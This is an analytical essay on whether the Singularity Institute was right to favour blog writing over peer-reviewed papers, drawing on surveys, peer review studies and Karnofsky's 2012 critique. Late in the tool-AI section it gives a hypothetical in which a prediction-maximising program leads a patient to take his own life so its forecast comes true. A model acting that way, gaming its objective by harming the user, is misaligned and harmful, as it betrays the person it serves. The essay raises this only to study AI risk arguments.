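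Writing was a smaller influence than the amount Muehlhauser and Vance argued about it might suggest. Among the listed influences, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, while books, blogs and other writing received 20 to 30%. One measure also let the staff count conversations with particular people, and on that measure the share for writing fell to about 15%, half the share for conversations.

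Open Philanthropy also asked how people had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and existential risk. Personal contact was the most common answer and played some part in 36% of cases. LessWrong and the Harry Potter serial had introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of people in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. School and university classes had introduced only about 4%, and Bostrom's work had introduced fewer still. His writings still ranked among the strongest influences, so he seems mostly to have persuaded people who had already heard of the subject from someone else.

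The survey is a poor record of the Institute's early years. The median respondent first came across these ideas in 2015, and Rose thought most of the influences people described happened between 2015 and 2018. Someone the Sequences had drawn in by 2010 was less likely to receive an invitation. The answers also depended on how the staff asked the question. In a sample of 50 people, about 20% chose a top influence from the list over one they had named earlier without prompting.

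### Those who came through a paper or a book

Vance asked Muehlhauser in 2012 which important people had come to the field through papers. Muehlhauser was still collecting the data and did not have permission to share most of it, but he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had both come to existential risk through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". He said that many others he had talked to in the field owed a great deal either to that paper or to Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

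Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003 in *Utilitas*, a peer-reviewed philosophy journal. He argued that if humanity could one day settle a large part of the universe, every year of delay would prevent a vast number of possible lives. Extinction would be far worse because it would eliminate the whole future rather than a small part of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument is short, self-contained and independent of any view about AI, so a reader could accept it without first learning Yudkowsky's vocabulary.

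Two people are a small sample, but both were significant recruits. Within weeks of that exchange, Muehlhauser listed Beckstead among four people who had developed the outline of a new paper on the case for AI risk. Matheny later ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and then the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. If the aim was to find a few exceptional people, reaching these two with a paper may have been worth more than reaching thousands of casual readers.

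Another commenter on Muehlhauser's exchange with Vance said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field. He partly credited the prestige of peer review, but thought it mattered more that the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained. An author can write that way for a website too, so his account is better evidence for writing carefully than for publishing in journals.

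Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) probably did more to publicize AI risk than any paper or blog post. A writer in the effective altruism community thought it had achieved what dozens of papers had not, and credited it with provoking comments from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak. That gives the book slightly too much credit, because Hawking and three other scientists had already warned about AI in a British newspaper in May 2014, two months before it came out. But it became a bestseller on a subject that most publishers would have thought hopeless ten years earlier.

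Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about journals. He wrote it for a wide audience, but he already had years of journal articles and an Oxford post, which presumably helped with the publisher and the press. Much of the thinking behind the book came from informal discussion. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the forthcoming book would cover only a small part of what researchers at the two institutes had worked out in conversation. The popular blog *Wait But Why* later published a long post based on Bostrom's and Kurzweil's work, and some of Open Philanthropy's respondents named that post as their introduction to the subject.

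### The people no survey reached

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who joined. LessWrong surveyed its readers, Open Philanthropy surveyed people it already knew and thought promising, and Muehlhauser asked contacts who had chosen to enter the field. Their figures leave out any capable researcher who read a few posts, disliked the tone and never came back.

A survey of people who joined the field can overstate how well a blog recruits, because it leaves out the people the blog put off. Suppose that a thousand able researchers hear about AI risk through a provocative blog (the numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones). The blog recruits 40 of them and irritates 200 so much that they ignore the subject from then on. If one in ten of those 200 would have joined later had they first read a careful paper, the blog has gained 40 people and lost 20, a net gain of 20.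 A dull paper that recruits 30 of the thousand and annoys nobody has done better, but the survey would count 40 recruits for the blog and 30 for the paper. If the blog put off only 50 people, its net gain would be 35, and it would do better than the paper.

Rose acknowledged this limitation. The survey mostly recorded success stories and would not have included anyone these communities had driven away completely. Open Philanthropy also expected to have missed many people because its advisers did not know them.

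The survey did include some people who were put off but stayed anyway. Rose associated ten of the 34 influences with the rationalist community, and on average these drew a larger share of negative reactions than the rest. There were exceptions, and some of the ten had a strong positive effect overall. Negative points made up less than 10% of the total for nearly every influence. But if some people who ended up in the field were put off, others probably felt it more strongly and left. One reader nearly did, dismissing Yudkowsky's ideas for years because of how he wrote and taking AI risk seriously only when Bostrom took it up.

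Papers also have unseen failures. Many people must have read "Astronomical Waste" and been unmoved, and many more never heard of it. This is a guess, but a paper that bores its readers probably does less lasting damage than a post that offends them.

### Did the blog select for agreement?

Karnofsky complained that the Institute looked for people who shared its preconceptions when deciding whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. In his reply, Muehlhauser mainly addressed a related doubt about whether the Institute was as rational as it believed, and he conceded that its staff had often overestimated themselves. He said little about how the Institute selected people.

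The Sequences acted as a filter, because someone who finished the whole series had probably agreed with a lot of it along the way. They are long, and they argue for definite positions on religion, physics and philosophy as well as on reasoning. A later commenter on LessWrong estimated their length at about 1,700 pages, with perhaps ten pages' worth of core idea that a reader could pass on. He complained that Yudkowsky had deliberately turned away people with the wrong views on religion or politics who might have supported the narrower cause.

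The blog could change minds, however. Another commenter told a sceptic that he had once had roughly the same doubts about AI risk, and that reading the Sequences had persuaded him otherwise. The surveys also show that readers disagreed with the Institute about its most important claim. Only one in six put AI first, and far more would have done so if the blog had selected strongly for agreement about AI.

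The Singularity Institute's staff probably believed in the problem they worked on, since people rarely take a low salary otherwise. The Future of Humanity Institute presumably hired believers too. The Singularity Institute's recruits differed in that so many of them had learned to reason from one author, which matters when colleagues check each other's work. Suppose each of two readers would miss a certain kind of mistake 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they learned from the same posts and have exactly the same blind spots, both will miss it 30% of the time, because the second reader catches none of the mistakes the first one missed. Recruiting by blog may have given the Institute more people to read its drafts without giving it nearly as many independent opinions.

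### Could the Institute have done both?

Yudkowsky himself did have to choose between papers and other work. He says on his website that he works outside the academic system and for some reason writes "extremely slowly in formal mode". In 2011 he planned to finish a book on rationality, then study mathematics for at least a year before returning to decision theory. The Harry Potter serial also took up part of his time over five years. These projects left him less time for papers, but they brought so many readers that he may well have made the right choice.

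The Institute as a whole was less constrained. According to Muehlhauser, most of its papers borrowed heavily from mailing-list discussions and LessWrong posts, so papers often began on the blog. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute posted ideas on LessWrong before turning them into papers. Even Yudkowsky's website lists both of his *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapters among his popular essays, alongside his beginner's introduction to Bayesian reasoning.

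Bostrom thought it was useful to have one organisation inside academia and one outside. A university group could more easily attract postdocs and get the attention of policymakers and the press, while the Singularity Institute could hire people with unusual backgrounds and run things like LessWrong. This is a good argument for keeping the blog, but a weaker one for publishing so little elsewhere before 2012, since the Institute could have submitted the papers it did write without closing the website.

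Funders still supported the blog long afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, as part of the funder's work to grow the community concerned with global catastrophes. Yudkowsky again addressed the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, built the book's website, according to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

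## Were academic incentives a good reason to stay away?

A better journal could in principle fix the practical complaints about slow decisions, extra work and a small readership, but no journal could fix what some of the Institute's supporters disliked about academia itself. They thought that academia rewards people for looking like good researchers, and that working for those rewards makes people think less well.

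### Yudkowsky and the status game

The complaint came up in the comments under Salamon's 2009 call for visiting fellows. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky had a relevant degree, a team of experts or a paper in a real mathematics journal. Another cited the rule in academic research that "if it's not published, it doesn't count," and called him a brilliant blogger who had done nothing else of value as far as anyone could see.

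Yudkowsky replied that a rule like that made him want to walk out on academia entirely. If a corporation applied the same rule to its internal journals, he wrote, he would dismiss its people as idiots playing elaborate games and go find someone interested in reality. He was happy for others at the Institute to write papers, but he wanted the people working directly on Friendly AI to follow a firm rule against spending time on appearances. He regarded this as a habit of thinking, not something to decide case by case. He doubted he lost much by dealing only with academics who were willing to discuss a blog post.

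He also expected that a journal article would not satisfy his critics. They had first told him to invent something new, and once he had, they told him to publish it in a journal. If he did that, he thought they would want support from prominent scholars, and then the agreement of the whole field. The only part of this "endless sequence" that appealed to him was working something out.

Some critics probably did keep demanding stronger evidence without ever changing their minds, and people who do that are not weighing evidence. But a reasonable outsider might ask for the same things in the same order, because journal acceptance, the backing of respected scholars and a consensus are progressively better evidence that a new idea is right. Such a reader can become more confident at each step and still want the next one. We can tell the two kinds of critic apart by whether their confidence changes.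 Yudkowsky had no journal article to show them, so he was guessing how they would respond to one.

The better part of his complaint was about what status-seeking does to the researcher. He wrote that he could have attached Greek symbols to the unfinished parts of his decision theory, and he thought earlier decision theorists had done that and then failed to notice how much work they had left. A commenter on Vance's 2012 essay made the related point that negative experimental results are hard to publish, which pushes authors to make their findings look better than they are.

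### Wei Dai's answer

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had worked in cryptography, said he hated status games too. He had once posted a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his homepage, and it had collected about eighty citations. He offered this in support of another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, who thought the rule Yudkowsky resented barely existed. Nesov argued that researchers have often built on work that circulated informally, and that they need a clear, self-contained explanation. Dai's design is a good example, though one success doesn't show how many good ideas posted to mailing lists were ignored.

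Dai still thought it could be rational to seek academic status. He could ignore it himself because he didn't need outside funding to work on what interested him, but the Institute's plans depended on donors, most of whom were unlikely to be experts in AI or decision theory. "What do they have to go on except status?" he asked. When Nesov called publication a bureaucratic formality in funding and hiring, Dai answered that it was "a human approximation to group rationality". People who can't judge a piece of work can still make sensible decisions about it by relying on people who can, and a publication record is an easy way to learn what the experts thought.

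Suppose, for illustration, that a donor thinks one in twenty unusual research programmes is sound, and that a good journal accepts 20% of papers from sound programmes and 2% from unsound ones. A single acceptance raises the donor's confidence from 5% to about 34%, while a single rejection lowers it only to about 4%, because good journals reject most sound papers too. An institute that is confident in its work therefore has much more to gain than to lose from submitting, apart from the time it takes.

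The philosopher Neil Levy (2023) later defended the same habit among scholars, arguing that who wrote a work and where it appeared can properly affect how good readers think it is.

Yudkowsky told Dai that this was fair enough, and that he was writing a book instead of a paper because some things had higher priority. That is a respectable answer, but it only concerns how he used his time and leaves out the claim that following academic incentives harms the researcher.

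In a later discussion of anthropic reasoning (what you can infer from the fact that you exist to observe anything), Dai said that university administrators need something to count when they hire and promote people, and refereed papers may be one of the best measures they have. He thought review could also help outsiders identify the experts in a field. But he saw no reason for the experts themselves to rely on it, because they come across few enough papers on their subject to read them, and shouldn't need the opinion of anonymous reviewers whose interests may be quite different.

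Another participant answered that this depends on how many cranks a subject attracts and how many semi-serious people repeat ideas that published papers have already refuted. The participant said that anthropic reasoning attracts lots of cranks. They thought the repetition of refuted ideas was a huge problem in philosophy generally, but weren't sure about anthropic reasoning. Dai had run a mailing list on the subject and found cranks easy to spot and ignore. He was probably right about a mailing list of enthusiasts, but cranks are harder to deal with for the famous physicists Muehlhauser had mentioned to Vance. Those physicists receive several purported unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and use peer review to decide what to open.

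On Dai's view, the Institute's researchers could ignore journals when they read each other's work, but they could not expect donors to do the same.

### Vance on conformity

Vance's essay made a different charge, that academia selects for conformity. Tenure is supposed to let professors work on whatever they want without fear of losing their jobs, but only a small and shrinking number of academics have it. Vance argued that universities put everyone on a single narrow track and remove anyone who deviates at any point, in order to keep fools from getting tenure. Vance cited the physicist Lee Smolin, who had described the same thing among string theorists in *The Trouble with Physics*. On this view, ideas as far from the mainstream as the Singularity, a common name for the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring, were unlikely to gain acceptance in academia.

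Muehlhauser saw no problem, because plenty of journals were likely to publish the kind of paper the Institute wrote, and some already had. Vance replied that an author who tries hard enough can always find a journal, but academic publishing still restricts what people say, forces them into awkward wording and makes academia a poor place to recruit. Muehlhauser agreed that it restricts what people say and partly agreed about the wording. He added that the Institute put only certain things into papers anyway.

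A commenter with a doctorate in experimental psychology thought the conformity was more useful than harmful, because academia has to keep crackpots out. He wrote that it would do this better if academics knew how common crackpots are.

Vance's argument is mostly about who gets an academic job. It would be a good reason for an unconventional researcher not to spend ten years trying to become a professor. The Institute's staff weren't trying to become professors, and they could submit a paper to a journal without joining the profession. The referees and editors would still have been people who had followed that narrow career track, so the argument applies indirectly to journals. How much this matters depends on how referees and editors behave, which researchers have studied.

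### Two committees, one paper

The best experiments on peer review come from NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with many more papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examined the 2014 data, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the 2021 results.

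| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the conference had run its review again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The 2021 committees did worst at choosing the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

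The figure of one half is less certain for 2014, when the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of roughly 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept. The 2021 figures are weaker because the chairs told authors that they had two sets of reviews, and some authors answered only the more favourable set. The 23% also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed 27% of the time.

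Many of the disagreements were mild. When the 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. In other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

Even so, a paper that one 2021 committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. That difference is useful to a donor in Dai's position, who can't read the paper. But it measures only agreement, and as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree perfectly and be wrong. They add that if referees are going to make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be better, because then no type of paper loses every time.

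If referees are merely noisy, an author with an unusual idea can try again, and the next decision will be partly independent of the first. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other publications, several of which they considered top-tier. If referees consistently dislike a kind of work, trying again just adds to the delay. The noise in these experiments is therefore a much better reason to resubmit a paper than to stop submitting.

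Yudkowsky and Vance could not have known these results, although studies of disagreement between referees go back at least to the early 1980s. The results may also be out of date. Reviewing at NeurIPS did not become noticeably noisier as the conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but both took place before chatbots could write a plausible review. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, 2025) discusses possible reforms to a system that many academics now describe as in crisis, and concludes that judging the system fairly would take much better data.

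### The errors referees miss

Whether referees notice mistakes matters more than whether they agree. In a *British Medical Journal* study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent them to 607 of the journal's reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made only a slight difference.

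If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working independently will together miss about a third of the errors, or three of the nine. In practice they would miss more, since some errors are harder to see and everyone overlooks the same ones.

The counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another of the journal's tests recalled listing three fatal flaws, saying the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look further if the editor wanted. A reviewer who has found enough flaws to reject a paper has little reason to look for more. Schroter and colleagues' results fit this to some extent. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers.

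It isn't clear how this applies to the Institute's work. A referee can't rerun a medical trial and has to trust the authors' account of it, whereas nearly everything a referee needs to check in a philosophical argument about a superintelligent AI's goals is on the page. But medical referees have a standard list of things that go wrong in trials, and nobody had such a list for arguments about superintelligence.

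### Does review punish unusual work?

The study that critics of peer review like best on this question comes from medicine. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to the Phys.org report *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 of those. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that were later cited most, and editors had turned away 12 of the 14 without sending them to referees.

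The journals accepted only 62 of the roughly 800 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, or about 8%. If they had picked those 62 by lottery, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would have been about one in three. So the journals showed no skill at spotting the most popular papers, but the result doesn't suggest that they were hostile to them. Citations are also a poor measure of originality, because many heavily cited papers describe useful methods. Overall, the manuscripts that referees liked better received more citations, and the study concluded that review had added value.

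Other studies of rejected papers mostly had similar results. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, manuscripts rejected by one journal received only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes similar findings from economics, where referees' recommendations predict citations even among papers that top journals reject. Cortes and Lawrence found that NeurIPS review scores correlated weakly with later citations among rejected papers (0.22) and essentially not at all among accepted ones (0.05). They concluded that referees are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation.

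NeurIPS had also asked referees to mark any paper they thought was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. Among accepted papers, these marks predicted citations slightly (0.16), and the two committees' marks agreed only weakly with each other (0.27). Referees seem able to recognise a little originality when asked to look for it.

There is better evidence that journals favour some subjects. Researchers recently analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends* reports that early in the Covid pandemic, *Science* was nearly six times more likely to publish work on immunology and RNA than social science about the disease. CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science* reports that authors' status mattered more than their gender, and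 that editors at *Science* rejected roughly 80% of submissions before peer review. These gaps might partly reflect differences in quality, but they fit Vance's complaint that people outside prestigious universities do worse. They also suggest that editors are often an outsider's main obstacle.

When G. E. Moore and later Gilbert Ryle edited *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, bias about how to do philosophy radically changed what it printed. Work that falls between specialisms can also be hard to publish. The paper that prompted Dai's remarks on anthropic reasoning was about how an agent should decide, while most philosophers in the area wanted to know what probabilities it should assign. Its author had expected to publish it but had always known that it didn't fit "the right silos".

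The Institute's work could easily have met the same reaction, but this is hard to judge because the Institute submitted so little before 2012 that it had hardly any rejections. The eight refereed papers it published in 2012 are evidence against a general refusal to publish work on AI risk, although some went to editors who already cared about the subject.

### The case for abolishing review before publication

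In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers of science Heesen and Bright (2021) argue for something close to what the Institute did. They propose that scientists post their work in an online archive as soon as they think it is ready, and that this count as publication. Journals would still curate collections of papers already in the archive, which they could referee at leisure.

Heesen and Bright judge the proposal only by whether it would help scientists produce knowledge efficiently. They expect that results would circulate sooner, researchers would decide for themselves how much time to spend reviewing, and libraries would save money. Careers would also depend less on the opinion of an editor and two or three referees, and more on what the whole field eventually made of the work.

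Heesen and Bright expect no change on other matters. Journals publish so many papers, to such different standards, that a reader learns little from knowing that a paper passed review somewhere. They also cite evidence that articles in prestigious journals are no more methodologically sound than articles elsewhere and are retracted more often. Referees rarely catch fraud either.

Heesen and Bright leave two questions open and call for more research on both. The first is whether outsiders would lose a useful guarantee without peer review, since journalists and policymakers can at least take acceptance to mean that a fairly disinterested expert thought a paper worth reading. The second is whether the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous authors to get more than their share of the credit, would get worse. A good journal can bring attention to an unknown author, and without that, readers might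 follow the names they know.

They conclude that abolition is better overall because each effect either favours it or is neutral on present evidence. That depends on counting the open questions as neutral, which is hard to accept in the Institute's case. Dai thought its donors needed the kind of guarantee that peer review may give outsiders, and the Institute was an unknown author on nearly every subject it wrote about.

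Darrell Rowbottom replied in the same journal, in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), that Heesen and Bright had ignored the cost of switching to the new system, overlooked ways in which review before publication helps to avoid bias, and failed to consider the harm that publishing more papers would cause.

The difficulty of switching systems is irrelevant to a small institute that had no system to dismantle, and its few papers a year would not have overwhelmed anyone. The objection about bias is more serious, because everyone on LessWrong knew which posts were Yudkowsky's, while referees at a journal with double-blind review don't know whose paper they are reading.

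The proposal also differs greatly from what the Institute did. Heesen and Bright would keep journals, but have them referee papers after publication and mark the ones that experts in the field approve of. The Institute posted its work, and for most of the decade no journal refereed it afterwards.

### Votes, donors and a small community

Heesen and Bright don't expect abolishing peer review to make scientists less conformist, which is a problem for Vance's argument. They think conformity comes from wanting credit. A scientist who wants recognition has to work on things that other scientists will notice and approve of, with or without referees. The same is true of someone who writes on a community blog, where a post's score shows readers' approval within hours.

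The votes do have advantages. A commenter who had spent 23 years in academic psychology and neuroscience argued that academics gain very little by criticising a popular theory, because they annoy everyone who likes it and need an exceptionally good paper to get anything in return. He preferred the Alignment Forum, a site linked to LessWrong for research on making AI systems do what people intend, where a short, useful criticism can earn visible credit. But he thought this worked only in a closed community of experts, and he specifically excluded LessWrong.

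He was commenting on *Some problematic aesthetics of what constitutes good work*, a LessWrong post in which a former academic complained that journals reward the wrong things. The former academic had sometimes put a lot of effort into an old controversy, found that one side had been right about everything, and seen no way to publish that. Another commenter on the post said that LessWrong had an even stronger "aesthetic of effort" than academia, and linked this to which posts get high votes. If that is right, a writer who left academia for LessWrong would still have to look hard-working.

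LessWrong readers rewarded some dissent, such as an objection to Vance's poll that received 40 net votes. But that objection was based on the site's own standards of evidence. A writer who rejected those standards, or thought the subject was silly, would have found it harder to win votes, much as an AI risk paper might have found it harder to get into *Mind*.

Reputation builds up outside journals too. In an essay on people who write opinions for a living, Bright and Heesen observe that people who start with more social media followers gain new ones more easily. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, so he had a bigger head start there than almost any professor has at a journal.

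Nobody seems to have compared the two systems properly. One way would be to send a random half of a batch of AI risk manuscripts to journals, post the other half on a blog, and ask independent experts some years later which half had improved more and contained fewer mistakes. Even *The rise and fall of peer review*, a fierce attack on the practice, admits that too much else in science has changed since the Second World War to tell whether review helped. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes a medical editor, Drummond Rennie, who said that if peer review were a drug it would never get onto the market, but LessWrong would also fail that standard because nobody has run trials of it.

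The Institute's staff could use journals with less risk of being influenced by them than most academics could, because, as Muehlhauser told Vance, their careers did not depend on getting into particular ones. But their salaries depended on donors, and Yudkowsky thought that donors who had not learned about common biases would prefer a more touching cause. If he was right, an organisation that lives on donations is under constant pressure to appeal to people's feelings, though the Institute did not necessarily give in to it. The donors who had learned to resist such appeals had often learned to do so from Yudkowsky's own posts, which made them less independent judges of his work. A few journal submissions a year would have given the Institute some opinions from people who had not learned from those posts.

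## Did avoiding review leave the claims untested?

People who called the Institute's claims untested could mean that no independent expert had checked them, that nobody had stated them precisely enough to check, or that nobody had compared them with what actually happens. A dozen experts could find no flaw in a clear argument that superintelligent AI will be dangerous, and it could still be wrong if developers build a different kind of machine from the one it describes.

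In peer review, experts check a paper and often make its claims more precise, because a referee who can't tell what an author means will usually ask. But referees seldom test claims against the world, and they don't wait thirty years to see whether a forecast comes true. The Institute would have had the problem of untested forecasts even if it had sent all its work to journals.

### What Karnofsky asked for

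Holden Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky before he posted his critique in May 2012. He made three objections to the Institute's case, mainly about precision and evidence.

Karnofsky began by imagining that the Institute's team had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were good for humanity, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the team switched the AI on. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and adjust them. The argument might use the wrong definition of safety, a worry he took from a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world.

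Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. He expected very capable AI to work as a tool by default, as most software did, and he thought a tool could help people solve the safety problem. He had found almost no public explanation from the Institute of why such an AI would have to be an agent.

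His last objection was that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised AI might change the world so much that any theory of Friendly AI written beforehand would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

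Karnofsky admitted that his case against the Institute was not tight, and he blamed the Institute's vagueness. It could have answered each objection in several ways, but had never made clear which answer it would defend.

He also had complaints about the organisation, which a LessWrong reader reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. He argued that if the claims were as important as the Institute believed, and it argued for them well, it should have had more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, but after watching them speak at Singularity Summits, he thought they disagreed with the Institute. He also complained that the Institute produced few publications per person and had passed up chances to test itself, for example by developing something commercially useful.

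He was most sceptical of the idea that the Institute's people were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he thought they didn't prove that their writer was rational, just as good essays about basketball don't prove that their writer can play. He wanted to see successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He wrote that when outsiders rejected the Institute's arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational instead of sharpening the arguments.

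Karnofsky's demands barely mention journal papers. He even gave "publish more papers" as an example of the Institute's very vague goals. Referees would probably have pressed the Institute on its vagueness, and a few acceptances would have been modest endorsements from people with relevant training. But Karnofsky would still have expected disaster after 100 excellent experts had checked the proof, so two or three anonymous referees would not have reassured him. His critique is strong evidence that the Institute's arguments were unclear and had little outside support, but much weaker evidence that publishing in journals would have fixed those problems.

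Karnofsky also arranged some review himself. Muehlhauser and nine other people read his draft, which is more than the number of referees who read most journal manuscripts. One of the draft's readers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the Institute officially endorsed.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion thread said that most of the critique's points had been present on the site for some time without becoming prominent. Another found the critique very persuasive, and said he had often heard on the site that giving to the Institute was a good idea. So LessWrong's users had tolerated these criticisms, but no one had put them together where an ordinary reader would notice.

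### What the Institute conceded

After reading the draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In July he answered them one by one in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

He agreed that the arguments were often vague. He had been writing papers and introductions to fix this, but said that setting out hundreds of arguments and answering the objections to them took a lot of money and time. He also agreed that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get any.

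The endorsements the Institute did have were hard for an outsider to weigh. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, cited one in an exchange published by GiveWell (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). He reported that Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead developer of general AI, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Under Muehlhauser's reply, a commenter called Looks the head of Google's general AI team, then withdrew the description because Google had no visible general AI team. Looks was an AI researcher and may well have meant what he said, but a donor would have had to find out who he was, what he worked on and how much of the Institute's case he accepted.

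On testing, Muehlhauser thought commercial products would mostly distract the Institute from its mission. An organisation that makes forecasts thirty years ahead can't get quick feedback on them. But he pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute made similar forecasts and still had outside recognition, including many peer-reviewed papers. This connected the complaint to peer review more directly than anything Karnofsky had written. Acceptance by a journal is feedback on whether a competent stranger can follow an argument and finds it sound, and the Institute could have been getting that feedback for years.

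In the Institute's defence, Muehlhauser said it had produced little research because it had focused on building a movement first. He also cited psychological research showing that rationality only weakly predicts success in life. If he was right, the Institute's lack of worldly success was little evidence of how well its staff reasoned. But Karnofsky still had no positive evidence that they reasoned better than other people, and Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running the organisation.

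His most useful reply was to the objection that the scenario needed too much to go right. He restated the case in four steps:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks.
2. They won't necessarily do things we like.
3. People can do things now that make a good outcome more likely.
4. They should start, because the work may take a long time and the change may come quickly.

None of these steps requires an intelligence explosion. The change could be sudden without one, for example if the world already had enough computers to run billions of copies of the first human-level program. Muehlhauser called this a computing overhang and listed it among the many ideas the Institute had not yet written up in detail.

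The four steps came from an outline for a paper that he and three colleagues wanted to write but lacked the resources for. By then the Institute was twelve years old and had published hundreds of thousands of words on reasoning and AI. One of its clearest short statements of why its work mattered was in a blog post answering a critic.

### The argument about tools

Yudkowsky answered the objection about tool AI himself. He argued that a tool sounds safe mainly because people describe it in English. Even Google Maps, which has an exact measure of how good a route is, can't examine every possible route. A program that plans cures for diseases would need to model the world, search an enormous number of plans, work out what the user wants, and explain the results, and any of these steps could go wrong.

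He borrowed one example from a LessWrong commenter. In it, a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The designers have told the program to prefer predictions that come true, and it predicts that the patient will soon die whatever he does. He believes it and takes his own life, so the prediction is correct and the disease is gone at no cost, though the program did nothing except answer a question.

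Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He thought a tool would need the same specialists as an agent, because in both cases someone has to work out from the mathematics what the machine would really do.

He answered the charge of negligence by saying that tool AI had not occurred to other people as the obvious solution either. He listed famous AI researchers, science fiction writers and the leading textbook, none of which had proposed it. This is a fair defence, and also a reason to doubt that referees would have raised the point. But Karnofsky later recalled that friends in technical fields had often found the tool idea intuitive. The Institute might have heard the objection years earlier if it had shown its arguments to more people like them.

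In the comments, Karnofsky said he had seen little formal precision in the debate about Friendly AI and thought the Institute should supply it. He tried to state his own proposal precisely using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and that its programmers would have no idea what its internal models referred to, so they couldn't simply read off what a plan would do to the world. Karnofsky answered that software developers often build displays that make complicated programs understandable.

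They didn't agree, but within a few comments they had narrowed a vague dispute to the fairly specific question of whether people can build a readable display for a system whose workings they don't understand. A good referee would have been pleased with that progress. Other readers had more trouble following the dispute. One said it was like watching a political debate, and that his opinion shifted back and forth with each point because he couldn't judge any of them.

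### An argument nobody had written down

Ben Goertzel had complained about the missing argument eighteen months before Karnofsky did. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, discussed the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without first proving it safe will very probably wipe out humanity. He was still an adviser to the Institute and had been its director of research, although he said the only research he had directed there was his own project.

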